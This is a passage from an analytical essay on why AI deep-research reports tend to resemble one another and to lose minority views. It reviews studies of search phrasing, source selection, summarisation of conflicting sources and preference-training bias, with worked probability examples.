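New sources did not lead the Anthropic agent to different overall verdicts, as none of its 18 reports named an overall winner. The OpenAI agent named a winner in six of its 18 reports and chose Microsoft each time. Every OpenAI report said that Alphabet had more upside, and most called Microsoft safer or more predictable. No report from either agent said that Microsoft had more upside or that Alphabet was safer or more predictable.

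When the prompt stated no priority, all 12 reports gave growth and resilience equal weight. When it did state one, 21 of 24 reports focused on it. When the prompt prioritized growth, four OpenAI reports ranked Microsoft higher because they took risk or predictability into account, and two Anthropic reports ranked Alphabet higher because it was growing faster. The other growth reports gave no ranking. The choice of agent could therefore reverse the answer, and a user with only one report would have no reason to suspect it.

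All nine reports that named one company as more resilient chose Microsoft, but for different reasons. The OpenAI agent's reports cited Microsoft's lower exposure to economic and advertising cycles, while the Anthropic agent's cited its credit rating. Different models can evidently reach the same conclusion through different arguments, which is some evidence against the strongest version of the complaint that these reports are alike.

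The small number of overall verdicts is only modest evidence for the complaint about weak positions. The prompt asked the agents to "research and compare" the companies, and a careful person might not have picked a winner either. Sharma and Suchdev had no human reports for comparison. They also tested models with search tools on a single task, and the commercial deep-research products may behave differently.

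Reports that use different sources can still resemble one another, for at least two reasons. First, many pages contain the same information. A company's quarterly revenue appears in its official filing, its press release and news articles. If two reports take the figure from different articles, they share no source, but the reader learns the same thing from both. Second, reports can use different examples to make the same point, as when two security reports name different products to illustrate a point about weak passwords.

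The other is that the same model writes the report each time. Its training affects which questions a company comparison answers, in what order, and whether it ends with a verdict. New search results can change the figures and examples without changing those choices.

*TaxoBench* (2026) offers limited evidence that search causes much of the variation between runs. It tests how well agents find research papers and organize them into categories like those of human experts. When a model received the same papers in all three runs, its scores on both main measures were fairly stable. They varied more when it had to find the papers itself. These results cover only scores, and two quite different texts can earn the same score.

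### The missing comparison

Readers most often complain that different deep-research reports make the same arguments, but no published study appears to have measured whether they do so more often than human reports. Kim and colleagues used the unique rate to measure this for essays. Overlap in names and web addresses is a poor substitute, because two reports could cite entirely different pages and reach the same conclusion for the same reasons, or cite the same filings and disagree.

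*CompareDR* (2026) already provides some of the material needed to calculate the unique rate. It includes 360 reports, one from each of nine systems on each of 40 tasks, which gives 36 pairs per task and 1,440 in total. The researchers collected the reports to compare quality, but someone could also extract the main arguments from each report and compare those.

Collecting the human reports would be harder. For a proper baseline, several experts would need to answer the same question independently, at similar length and with similar research time. This would be expensive, but we would learn more about homogenisation from even five expert reports on each of ten questions than from another thousand AI reports without a baseline.

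### One-sided answers to leading questions

If averaging were the whole explanation, a report on a controversial question would at least include both sides. Venkit, Laban and colleagues tested this in *DeepTRACE* (August 2025) with 168 questions based on ProCon, a website that sets out the arguments for and against contested policies. They classed an answer as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement on each side, so a single sentence of disagreement was enough to pass.

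Most of the deep-research products failed it on more than half of the questions:

| Product | One-sided answers |
|---|---|
| You.com ARI | 0% |
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% |
| You.com deep research | 63.1% |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% |

These results suggest that the systems don't simply give every side a paragraph. But they don't show that the systems form strong opinions of their own, because the questions were leading. One was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", which presupposes one side and calls for reasons to support it.

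Venkit and colleagues show the effect with a pair of questions about bottled water. GPT-5 deep research mostly argued for a ban when asked why we should ban it, and mostly argued against one when asked why we should not. Someone who saw only one of the reports would think it took a firm position, but that position came from the wording of the question.

The answers were more cautious in tone than in content. For each deep-research product, no more than 20% of answers were both one-sided and written with the highest level of confidence. A report can therefore include many careful qualifications and still leave out every argument against the view in the question.

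The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model sorted the statements into for and against. The researchers report how well its ratings of confidence and factual support matched human judgements, but not how well its sorting did. It would also help to know how the same products answer neutral versions of the questions. The neutral prompts about Microsoft and Alphabet always produced balanced reports, which suggests that wording matters a great deal, but those prompts went to different systems and concerned a much less heated subject.

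## How search decides which views reach the report

As the bottled-water questions showed, a user's wording can determine which side a report takes. A deep-research agent rewords the question every time it searches, and its wording determines which pages it can find. A view that appears on none of those pages has little chance of reaching the report.

### Turning the question into search phrases

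*Collaborative Search Meets Large Language Models* (Gong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps for an agent that answers questions in a group chat. A language model rewrites the request as a self-contained search phrase. A search engine returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, a link and a short snippet. The agent fetches the pages, and the model extracts what is relevant to the search phrase. A deep-research agent repeats these steps with new phrases.

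An agent researching American income inequality might well search for "causes of rising income inequality United States". That query presupposes the rise, so it will mostly match pages that explain it. To find the economists who dispute the rise, the agent would first have to know that the dispute is about measurement, then search for phrases about transfers, tax returns or the definition of income.

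Agents often base their searches on what the model already believes. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) gave agents hard questions with one short answer and traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than from a page it had retrieved. The share rose above 60% later in the search, when the agents had more pages to draw on. Guessing an answer and then checking it is sensible when a question has one answer, but on a disputed question it would favor the view the model knows best.

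Agents also write poor queries. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 look for errors in the step-by-step records of two agents on 100 hard fact-finding tasks. GPT-5 found vague or repetitive queries in 47 tasks for one agent and 41 for the other. It also found that the agents relied on snippets instead of opening the pages in 17 and 20 tasks, respectively. A snippet can fit a page's main point but seldom a qualification or an unusual argument further down.

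Even trivial edits to a query can change which sources a search returns. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) made small edits to 200 queries, such as changing "what is" to "what's". They compared the ranked source lists on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), with more weight on the top results. For AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its ordinary results, two runs of the same query scored 0.69, while an edited query scored 0.49 against the original. For ordinary Google results, the corresponding scores were 0.86 and 0.74. These edits kept the meaning the same, so a phrase that assumes a different answer could presumably change the results much more.

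### What the search engine puts first

Search engines rank pages mainly by relevance and source authority, which tends to help well-known sites. Most of the evidence suggests that AI search uses popular sites somewhat less than ordinary search does. Grossman and colleagues ran 11,500 queries in December 2025 and checked how many of the sources were among the 1,000 most popular websites.

| Share from the 1,000 most popular sites | All sources | First-ranked source |
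|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Google search | 37.8% | 52.7% |
| AI Overviews | 36.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 27.9% | 32.6% |

*Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) found that 53% of the sites AI Overviews drew on were missing from Google's first ten results, and 27% were missing from its first hundred. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) also found that AI Overviews drew on less popular sites slightly more than ordinary search did. Sites outside the million most popular made up 23.3% of AI Overview references and 21.2% of ordinary results.

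A high rank in ordinary search still helps a site appear in AI search. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that when both returned the same site, it was most often ordinary search's top result (23% of cases for Bing and 15% for Google). *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found that Wikipedia was the most cited site in all three systems it compared, although ChatGPT's search cited it for 49% of queries and ordinary Google listed it for 81%.

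These studies measure how many people visit a site, which is a poor guide to how unusual its content is. A little-read investment blog, for example, may repeat what major newspapers have already reported. The figures therefore weaken the claim that AI search sends everyone to the same big sites, but they don't show that it finds rarer views.

AI systems may also have fewer sources to draw on for less familiar subjects. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) covers 216 queries that compare products or brands, half of them popular and half niche. For the niche queries, different AI search engines relied on a concentrated set of shared sources. A user who asks a second system about an obscure product may therefore get much the same sources.

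### Pages the agent cannot open

Some publishers deliberately keep AI systems out, in addition to the paywalls that The Economist's columnist complained about. Grossman and colleagues found 21 well-known publishers, including Nature, Wiley, ScienceDirect, Reuters and the BBC, that Gemini never cited even though they appeared regularly in Google's results. All 21 had used a setting to opt their pages out of Gemini's training and answers. AI Overviews may still use such pages, but they also cited sites with this setting less often than ordinary search did.

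Other sites block automated visitors altogether. In Yu and colleagues' records, these blocks stopped one agent at 392 of its 4,666 steps on the hard fact-finding tasks, or about one in twelve.

Blocked pages do more harm to rare views than to common ones. If Reuters blocks an agent, the agent can find the same news on dozens of other sites. But if only one historian has challenged the standard reading of Adam Smith, in a single journal article, and the agent can't open that journal, the report may miss the argument entirely unless there is a free copy or someone else has described it.

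### How much the agents read

Wang and colleagues logged what their ten agents did while writing the financial reports. Claude-Opus-5.5 made 53 searches and read 50 pages per report, while Gemini-3.8-Flash made 13 searches and read 5 pages. The ten agents read about 16 pages per report on average.

Suppose that 2% of the relevant pages on a subject take an unusual view, and that an agent reads pages at random. The chance that it reads at least one of them in *n* pages is

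$$P = 1 - 0.98^n$$

An agent that reads 5 pages at random has about a 10% chance of reading at least one of the unusual pages, and one that reads 50 has about a 64% chance. Real agents don't choose pages at random, and both chances are smaller if the search engine ranks the unusual pages low or the agent's search phrases don't match them.

Portals and financial media supplied 29% of the pages the agents read, and official sources such as company filings supplied 20%. Sites that host analysts' research reports supplied only 1.7%. The prompt had ruled out other institutions' conclusions, so this low share is weak evidence that agents would neglect expert opinion if free to choose.

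When Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same task, those that read more pages tended to write slightly more complete reports. The correlation between pages read and completeness was 0.24 using one AI judge's scores and 0.16 using the other's. Agents that read more also wrote more, and the study can't fully separate the effect of reading from the effect of length.

The agents also saw only part of each page, because a separate model, GPT-5, read the page and passed on only the content relevant to the agent's goal. This saves a lot of space, but the original framing of the question then filters the material a second time. If the goal is to find the causes of rising inequality, a paragraph on why the rise may be a statistical artifact could easily look off topic. Wang and colleagues did not test how much the extraction removed.

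Gong and colleagues' study of 80 students suggests that useful material is lost when agents' answers replace web pages. The students worked in pairs to research subjects such as air pollution with different search tools, and then each wrote a short report. Reports assembled from copied web pages were better than those assembled from copied agent answers, because the pages gave the students more material to choose from. However, the students paraphrased more independently when they used the agents. The study examined the richness of reports written by people, not whether rare views were included, so it is only indirect evidence about deep research.

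### A preference for famous papers

Popularity is easy to measure in academic work because databases count each paper's citations. *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o without search, giving it the title, abstract and publication details of 10,000 papers and asking it to suggest references for each. The researchers could match about 43% of its 274,951 suggestions to real publications. About 90% of the matched references were among the most cited 10% of papers in their field and year. Over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share in the original papers' references.

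A model that has to cite from memory will recall famous papers best. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared citations by purpose. They took 1,746 language-technology papers, removed the sentences containing citations one at a time, and had six models write a replacement with the same number of references. Depending on the model, the references it chose had been cited up to 4.5 times as often as those people had chosen for the same purpose. The gap was widest for citations that supported a claim. It was much smaller for citations that disputed or contrasted with earlier work, and there two models chose less-cited papers than people did.

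The models also used citations to contrast with earlier work less often. An AI judge classed 19% of the human citations as contrasting, compared with 11% to 17% of the models'. In one example, the human authors had cited a study showing that language models fail to use an understanding of other people's minds when they make decisions. GPT-5.1 filled the gap with a better-known paper that gave nearly the opposite impression, reporting that such an understanding may have emerged in language models.

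However, human citation habits are a flawed standard. Between 7% and 10% of the human citations went to the authors' own work or that of direct collaborators, compared with at most 1.6% of the models' citations. The models may therefore introduce researchers to work from outside their own circle, even if much of it is already widely cited.

### When ten pages are one source

An agent that finds the same claim on ten pages may treat it as well established, even if all ten took it from one press release and so provide only one piece of evidence.

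Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and anyone who investigates it properly gets the right answer 80% of the time. One investigation that supports the claim makes it four times as likely to be true as false. Each further independent investigation multiplies those odds by four if it supports the claim and divides them by four if it doesn't. Now an agent finds eight pages in favor and two against. If it treats all ten as independent, the odds in favor are

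$$\frac{4^8}{4^2} = 4^6 = 4096 \text{ to } 1$$

But suppose the eight pages all repeat one investigation, while the two against it each did their own. The odds are then

$$\frac{4}{4^2} = \frac{1}{4}$$

or four to one against the claim. The minority view on the page count is the better supported one, and an agent that counts pages will report the opposite with great confidence.

Copying is often only partial. Ten firms may estimate the size of a market with their own methods but some of the same underlying data. If the errors in any two estimates have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* estimates is only as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

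$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

With ten estimates and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to about 1.8.

Many pages don't name their source, so it takes work to discover that they share one. Benedict Evans had to trace OpenAI's smartphone figure this way. A large number of matching pages isn't suspicious in itself, since true and well-tested claims get repeated too, but the count alone doesn't show whether a claim was tested or copied.

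Citing several sources can also make support for a claim look broader than it is. Before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues searched for who had won. The AI Overview declared Paul the winner and cited several sources, but the claim appeared in only one of them, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account.

### Pages written by AI

Some of the pages that AI systems now cite were written by AI. *User First Intelligence* (2026) reports an audit in which Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 queries to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. An AI-text detector classed about 16% of the distinct sources these systems cited as AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes in both directions, so this is a rough estimate. *User First Intelligence* also describes a 2026 study in which Kakimov and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited AI-generated pages more often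 than human-written ones on subjects such as health and money, even after accounting for search rank.

Grossman and colleagues asked what members of Congress and their defeated opponents were known for, and found that Gemini relied on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model, more than ordinary Google search did.

AI-written pages make dependent sources harder to detect. Two site owners who ask different models for an article may publish the same argument without having seen each other's work. The newspaper debates showed how likely this is. An agent that checked the two articles for copied text or a shared press release would find neither, and could reasonably treat them as independent support. But both articles would reflect what language models tend to write, and the model summarizing them tends to write the same thing.

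### Does searching widen the view?

There is good evidence that a model without search would be narrower still. Wright and colleagues found that models made more varied claims when given search results. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues also measured how many of the relevant concepts each system covered on 100 trending topics. A version of GPT-4o that always searched covered 72%, slightly more than ordinary Google results at 67%. A version that decided whether to search covered 51%. It also described the boxer Ricky Hatton as alive when users were searching for the cause of his death.

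On less urgent questions, however, the systems often covered a similar range of topics even though some read far more pages than others. Searching clearly supplies facts the model lacks, but it may not supply a different way of looking at the subject.

Liu and colleagues tested whether web search made GPT-5.1 more critical of the work it cited. They took 599 of their missing citations, chosen so that people had used a third of them to dispute or contrast with earlier work. GPT-5.1 did so in 10.9% of cases from memory and 10.2% with live web search. The critical papers were presumably no harder to find than the others, but the model still seldom wrote critical sentences. The test covered only the tone of the citations, so search may still have led the model to less famous papers.

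An experiment in *LiveBrowseComp* shows how much agents depend on what they already know. Researchers removed every document that supported the right answer from a searchable collection. Working from memory, six models had answered an average of 26.1% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. When they could search the stripped collection, the average fell to 6.2%. The paper concludes that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses. The result also shows that agents will abandon a correct answer when they can't find a page that supports it, which puts good ideas that few people have written about at a disadvantage.

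The researchers then wrote 335 new questions that depended on obscure facts from the previous 90 days, so memory was almost useless. Agents with search scored 25 to 40 percentage points lower on these than on the older questions, although people needed about the same effort for both sets.

Even when an agent retrieved evidence for the answer, that evidence appeared in its reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time, depending on the model. These questions had one correct answer, so a useful page should have been easy to recognize. An unusual argument on a disputed question has to compete with pages that all seem relevant and contradict it.

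## How the system combines sources that disagree

Once an agent has found an unusual view, it still has to combine that view with everything else it has read. People often use the word "averaging" for several different ways of doing this, each of which loses something different.

### The middle, the majority and the list

Suppose an agent has read six studies of how much the richest 1%'s share of American income has risen since the 1960s. Four put the rise at 10 percentage points. The other two, which count taxes and government benefits, put it at 1 point. (The studies and figures are imaginary.)

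If the agent averages the six figures, it reports a rise of 7 points, although no study found anything close to 7. Averaging would make sense if all six studies had measured the same thing with random errors, which is why medical researchers pool the results of similar trials, but these studies measured different things. An agent that does the same in words writes a sentence such as "inequality has risen moderately", which sounds judicious although nobody holds that view.

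If the agent takes the majority position, it reports 10 points, which is at least a real finding that a reader can look up. But the report omits the two dissenting studies, so the reader doesn't learn that the answer depends on taxes and benefits. Omitting them can also create a false consensus.

Counting the pages on each side is also misleading when pages share a source. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao that had all passed an automatic correctness check. In 33.2% of them, several of the cited pages traced back to one origin.

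The agent could also include every study, either by writing that estimates range from 1 to 10 points or by giving each camp a paragraph. But the reader wouldn't learn why the estimates differ or which one to use.

A good analyst would explain that the gap comes from taxes and benefits, then choose the measure that fits the question. If the reader wants to know what people can afford to buy, that may well be the figure that fewer sources report. Every fact in this answer comes from the sources, but few of them may explain it this way.

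The right fix depends on how the system combines its sources, because a fix for one method can make another worse. Taking a middle position or listing the views leads to a weak position, while following the majority leads to a firm one that leaves out rare views. An instruction to "take a clear stance" might only move a system from listing views to following the majority.

### Why a finding that appears once tends to vanish

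Two illustrative calculations show how easily this happens. Their inputs are assumptions, not measurements.

Suppose that 5% of the relevant pages contain a certain finding, and that an agent reads 20 pages at random. By the formula used earlier for unusual pages, it has a 64% chance of seeing the finding at least once. Now suppose that the model writing the report treats repetition as a sign of importance and keeps only what appears on at least three pages. If *X* is the number of pages with the finding, the chance of that is

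$$P(X \ge 3) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.05^k\, 0.95^{20-k} \approx 0.08$$

The agent would read the finding in nearly two out of three runs but report it in about one in thirteen. It would report a finding that appears on half of all pages in more than 99.9% of runs.

Keeping the claims that recur across sources is a reasonable rule, because a claim that appears on only one page in 20 may be a mistake, and a writer with limited space has to cut something. But the rule also cuts insights that appear on only one page.

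The other calculation concerns repeated summaries. Suppose that material passes through three stages: a summary of the page, a sub-agent's report and the final text. Each stage keeps a repeated claim 95% of the time and a one-off claim 70% of the time. The chances of surviving all three are

$$0.95^3 \approx 86\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.70^3 \approx 34\%$$

The gap grows from 25 percentage points at one stage to about 51 by the end. No single summary would look badly biased, so someone who checked only one stage might think the system was working well. This calculation assumes that each stage decides independently. A claim striking enough to survive one summary is probably more likely than average to survive the next, so the real loss could be smaller.

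### Majorities that contradict each other

Taking the majority view also causes a problem when a report covers several connected questions. Suppose three sources discuss the gap between rich and poor. If the gap before tax has grown a lot, and taxes and benefits narrow it only as much as they used to, then the gap after tax must have grown a lot too.

| | The gap before tax has grown a lot | Taxes and benefits narrow it only as much as before | The gap after tax has grown a lot |
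|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Source B | Yes | No | No |
| Source C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each source is internally consistent. According to Source B, taxes and benefits now do much more to narrow the gap, and according to Source C, there was little growth to offset. But each premise is supported by a majority of the sources, while the conclusion that follows from them is rejected by a majority. An agent that reported the majority view on each question would therefore take an inconsistent position that none of its sources supports.

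Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and legal scholars noticed it earlier in courts with several judges. Such a court can vote on the premises and deduce the verdict, or vote directly on the verdict, and the two procedures can give opposite results. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the problem is not limited to majority voting. No rule can guarantee a consistent result if it accepts every consistent set of opinions and treats all voters alike and all propositions alike.

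The analogy with a research report is limited, because a language model doesn't count votes on each claim and sources rarely answer the same yes-or-no questions. The closest match is a report whose sections on incomes, taxes and living standards each draw on different pages. Even then, the model that writes the final text may detect the contradiction. The easiest fix is to soften one of the statements, for example by saying that the gap after tax has grown "by some measures". If this happens often, some of the vagueness in these reports could come from trying to reconcile majority answers that contradict each other, though this is conjecture. Still, choosing the most popular answer to each question is not a reliable way to reach a coherent position.

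### Experiments with film reviews

Researchers have used film reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes to test how models merge conflicting opinions, because critics disagree openly and the site publishes both the share of positive reviews for each film and a short staff-written summary of its reception.

DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, gave models about 27 reviews per film. They used a separate program to estimate how positive each summary was and compared this with the share of positive reviews. The tone of GPT-4's summaries explained 81% of the variation in that share between films, compared with 70% for staff-written summaries. For the older and smaller models, the figure was between 16% and 61%.

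The models did worse on two further tests. When the researchers shuffled the reviews, the tone of the summaries changed, though the order shouldn't matter. GPT-4's summaries changed less than most. The researchers also took films with mixed reviews and deleted the positive reviews in steps of 10%, then did the same with the negative ones. The summaries generally changed too little, and tended to jump from negative to positive instead of following the mix. On these altered sets, GPT-4's figure fell from 81% to 46%. DeYoung and colleagues speculate that models may have memorized the original summaries in training. If so, a model that seems to be merging its sources may be partly recalling a film's reputation.

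To fix this, they generated five different summaries, chose the one whose tone was closest to the expected average, and published nothing if none came close. This raised the best older model's score from 61% to 77%, but GPT-4 hardly improved.

All of this treats the mean as the right answer. If half the critics love a film and half hate it, a summary calling it "decent" would get full marks. The researchers wrote that a summary of mixed reviews should mention that critics disagreed, but their score can't detect whether it does.

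Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, went after this directly. They used 914 films with about 94 short reviews each, and compared ways of turning the reviews into one summary. In the simpler method, called fusion, a model receives all the reviews and a request to combine them. The alternative settles the disagreement before any model starts writing:

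1. A model reads each review and scores up to seven aspects of the film, such as plot, script and pacing, from 0 (bad) to 1 (good).
2. A program goes through all 128 possible verdicts on the film, each of which calls every aspect either good or bad.
3. It measures how far each verdict is from each critic, adds up the distances, and picks the verdict with the smallest total. If several tie, it averages them.
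4. A model turns the winning verdict into sentences and then into a paragraph.

The total distance for a verdict *w* is

$$D(w) = \sum_{c} \sum_{j} \left| w_j - c_j \right|$$

where *w*ⱼ is the verdict on aspect *j* and *c*ⱼ is critic *c*'s score for it. The program skips any aspect that a critic doesn't mention.

Suppose three critics like the script and two don't. The program labels the script good because that contradicts two critics instead of three. Aghaebe and colleagues present the method as an alternative to majority voting, but each aspect contributes to the total separately, so the program picks the majority view on each one unless some rule links them. A script that 51 of 100 critics like and a script that 99 like both come out as good, and the model that writes the summary receives no information about the dissenters.

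The general method does allow linking rules, which can rule out incoherent verdicts. Applied to the three sources on inequality, with a rule that the conclusion is true exactly when both premises are, it produces a three-way tie, because the positions of Sources A, B and C each have a total distance of 4. Averaging the three positions would make the verdict incoherent again, so the writer has to choose one of them.

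An AI judge, GPT-4.1, rated each summary out of 10 on several criteria. One was how clearly it expressed disagreement among the critics:

| Model | Fusion alone | Merging first, then fusion |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3B | 1.18 | 6.55 |
| LLaMA-8B | 3.25 | 6.77 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.68 | 6.75 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.36 | 6.53 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.35 |

The separate merging step greatly improved the two LLaMA models' results, barely changed the Qwen models' and made GPT-5's worse. Part of the improvement was that LLaMA produced a summary at all. In the paper's example, both LLaMA models responded to the fusion request with code or instructions for writing it.

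The method discards dissenting views but still scores well for showing disagreement, and the same example, a drama called *The Words*, suggests a likely reason. After merging, the models wrote that strong performances couldn't make up for a weak plot, which contrasts parts of the film rather than critics' opinions. GPT-5, working directly from the reviews, wrote that the performances and the look of the film "receive some praise" despite a poor reception overall. Only GPT-5's version shows that opinions differed, but the judge may have given credit for both.

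The researchers also read the summaries of 50 films themselves. They found that merging made the models more consistent, and that GPT-5 was the most systematic at separating majority from minority views when it worked from the reviews. Models therefore tend to flatten disagreement, but not always. A strong model can report a split when it has the whole dispute in front of it, which here was only about 2,000 words per film. A deep-research system reads far more, and the model that writes the report is often given only notes.

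### How often disagreement goes missing

Tests on other kinds of text suggest that summaries leave out a lot of disagreement. *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (Huang, Laban and colleagues, 2023) covers 245 news stories, with ten articles on each, and identifies questions that the articles answered differently. GPT-4's summaries were about 96% accurate but included only 37% of the differing answers. Models that read all ten articles at once covered the common answers well. Models that were given five important sentences from each article did better on the rare answers, perhaps because every article then had an equal share of the space. *Summarizing Multiple Documents with Conversational Structure for Meta-Review Generation* (Li, Hovy and Lau, 2023) reports a similar problem with scientific peer reviews. Two reviewers' ratings were more than four points apart in 13.6% of its cases,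 and the models of the time struggled to handle the conflict.

These models are now old, but the problem has not gone away. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a test in which models summarized 1,000 people's opinions on a policy question. Every model was worse at representing people who said they thought their own view was a minority one. A summary that gave each view space in proportion to its support would do the same, so this is not necessarily unfair.

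In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave three fairly small models 100 contested questions and web pages that disagreed about the answers. They split the models' answers into single claims and compared every claim with every page. For 50% to 56% of the claims, at least one page supported the claim and another contradicted it. A claim that acknowledged both sides counted as supported, so most of these claims ignored part of the evidence. Asking the models for balance changed the figure by less than two percentage points. The measure may be a little harsh, because if an answer gives each side its own sentence, both sentences could be counted as ignoring evidence.

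Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 review 100 runs from each of two deep-research systems. It flagged 10 runs from one and 23 from the other for overlooking conflicting sources or relying too heavily on one source. Most of these runs also contained unsupported claims (9 of the 10 and 18 of the 23), so the systems seem to have had trouble with sources in general. The rates are low compared with the other results, but many research tasks involve little conflict, and the published figures don't show how often the systems failed when sources did conflict.

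Sometimes a single page that states its answer plainly can outweigh much better evidence, and the agent doesn't average its sources at all. *DRNOISE* (2026) left all the accurate records in place and added one plausible document that directly stated a conflicting answer. The accuracy of four otherwise strong agents fell by 66 to 88 percentage points. This doesn't help an unusual argument that takes several pages to set out, because it is neither widely repeated nor simply stated.

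### Outlines and summaries of summaries

Many systems plan a report's contents before reading the sources. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes the designs of three leading open-source systems. In one of them, MS-Agent, the lead agent writes its plan before any search, and another agent later writes the report one chapter at a time.

A plan like this has to come from the user's wording and from what the model already believes. A plan for a report on income inequality might have chapters on the causes of rising inequality, its effects and possible policies. A study that disputes whether inequality has risen then has no obvious place in the plan. The writer can leave it out or mention it in a paragraph on "debates and limitations", even though the study, if correct, would undermine all three chapters. An agent that writes one chapter at a time is especially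 likely to miss this problem. None of these studies measured how many arguments an early outline excludes, so the size of the effect is unknown.

*MuninAI* (2026) describes a research agent whose plan is a list of sub-questions, each marked as open, resolved or unresolvable. The agent can add sub-questions or change which one it pursues next in response to a paper it reads. When papers disagree, the final text is meant to show the disagreement "rather than silently averaging it".

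Sub-agents create a different risk, because the agent that writes the report works from their summaries. Hirsch and colleagues sampled sentences from each stage of the three systems and checked whether the material the agent had received supported them and whether the citations were right. In MS-Agent, 0.9% of sentences in written summaries of a single page had faults, compared with 46.6% in the notes that its research agents wrote from several such summaries. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the rate was 62.0% in summaries that covered all the results of a search and 70.8% in the research agents' notes. Different stages sometimes used different models, so merging may not be the only cause, and the faults were invented content and bad citations, not lost disagreement. Still, these systems handle one document much better than several at once, and an agent can only find disagreement between sources by comparing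 them.

The instructions to sub-agents may add to the problem. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (2025) prints a prompt for turning a sub-agent's long report into a "direct, comprehensive, and clean answer" for its manager. The prompt also includes an instruction to preserve the structure of the original information, so it isn't an order to hide disputes. But a model asked for one clean answer may still leave out that two of the six studies disagree. The lead agent may then have no procedure for combining the answers. In a system that *Context Cartography* (2026) examines, sub-agents choose and condense what they send back, and the results are placed side by side, with no explicit step to merge them or remove duplicates.

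A summary can also hide how well supported a claim is. According to *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), an agent that continues from a summary can't tell which entries were established and which the summarizer inferred. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure followed a specific entry in the summary. The tasks were not research reports, but a lead agent reading a sub-agent's note has the same problem. If the sub-agent writes that inequality has soared, the lead agent can't tell whether that was a finding, an assumption or a four-to-two majority. In tests for *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), sub-agents' messages contained a progress report, a request and the supporting evidence, and removing the evidence reduced success the most.

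Compressing search records does much less harm when a question has one right answer. *ParallelMuse* (2025) argues that these records are so repetitive that an agent can shrink them without losing anything it needs to work out the answer. That is plausible for finding a date or a name, but on a disputed question, a detail irrelevant to the main answer may be the whole basis of the opposing one.

The clearest evidence on repeated summaries comes from *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026), which used 56 small text games with hidden rules. Either a single agent played a game eight times and remembered everything, or eight agents played it once each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. All six models learned less when they passed notes. For most of them, the eighth agent did only about as well as the single agent did by its fourth attempt.

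Correct rules usually survived from one note to the next. For the two strongest models, a rule stated correctly in one note was still correct in the next 87% to 89% of the time. At that rate, about two-thirds of correct rules would survive three handovers, between the 34% and 86% in the earlier illustration. The larger problem was information that never got into the notes. Some rules only became clear after several games, and each agent left out observations that it couldn't yet interpret. Telling agents to keep a careful ledger of confirmed and open points made little difference. But when the agent writing each note could read the full record of earlier games, notes of the same length recovered 70% and 82% of the loss for the two strongest models, on the games where they had lost most.

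Something similar could easily happen with the six studies of inequality. One sub-agent reads that a study counts government benefits, and another reads that a different study relies on tax returns. Neither detail seems important alone, so both sub-agents leave it out and send only the estimates, 1 point and 10 points. Together, the details would have explained the dispute. Without them, the lead agent can choose a middle figure, side with the majority or list both estimates, but it can't give the analyst's answer.

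Giving the writer more of the original text helps with accuracy. When Hirsch and colleagues replaced the research agents' notes in AI-Q with extracts from the pages they cited, the share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and the reports' quality scores hardly changed. The experiment didn't measure whether the reports also contained more disagreement.

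## How training favours typical and balanced answers

Two models that receive the same pages can still write quite different reports, because post-training affects which of many possible answers a model gives. Training on people's preferences can make answers more typical by accident. Some of the balance in reports is deliberate, because developers ask their models to be even-handed on contested questions.

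### Raters who prefer familiar text

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that when people train a model by choosing between pairs of answers, they tend to pick the more familiar one if both are equally good. It bases this on findings in psychology that people tend to like things they have met before and to believe statements that are easy to read. The reward model learns this preference, which the paper calls typicality bias, from the raters' choices and passes it on to the language model.

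To measure familiarity, they used a base model, which is a language model that has had no post-training. It has only learned to predict raw text, so the probability it gives a piece of writing is a rough guide to how typical that writing is. In their model, the reward for an answer has three parts:

$$\text{reward} = q + \alpha \log p + \text{noise}$$

Here *q* is how good the answer really is, *p* is the probability the base model gives that answer to the question, and α is the strength of the bias toward typical answers. If α is positive, the more typical of two equally good answers gets the higher reward.

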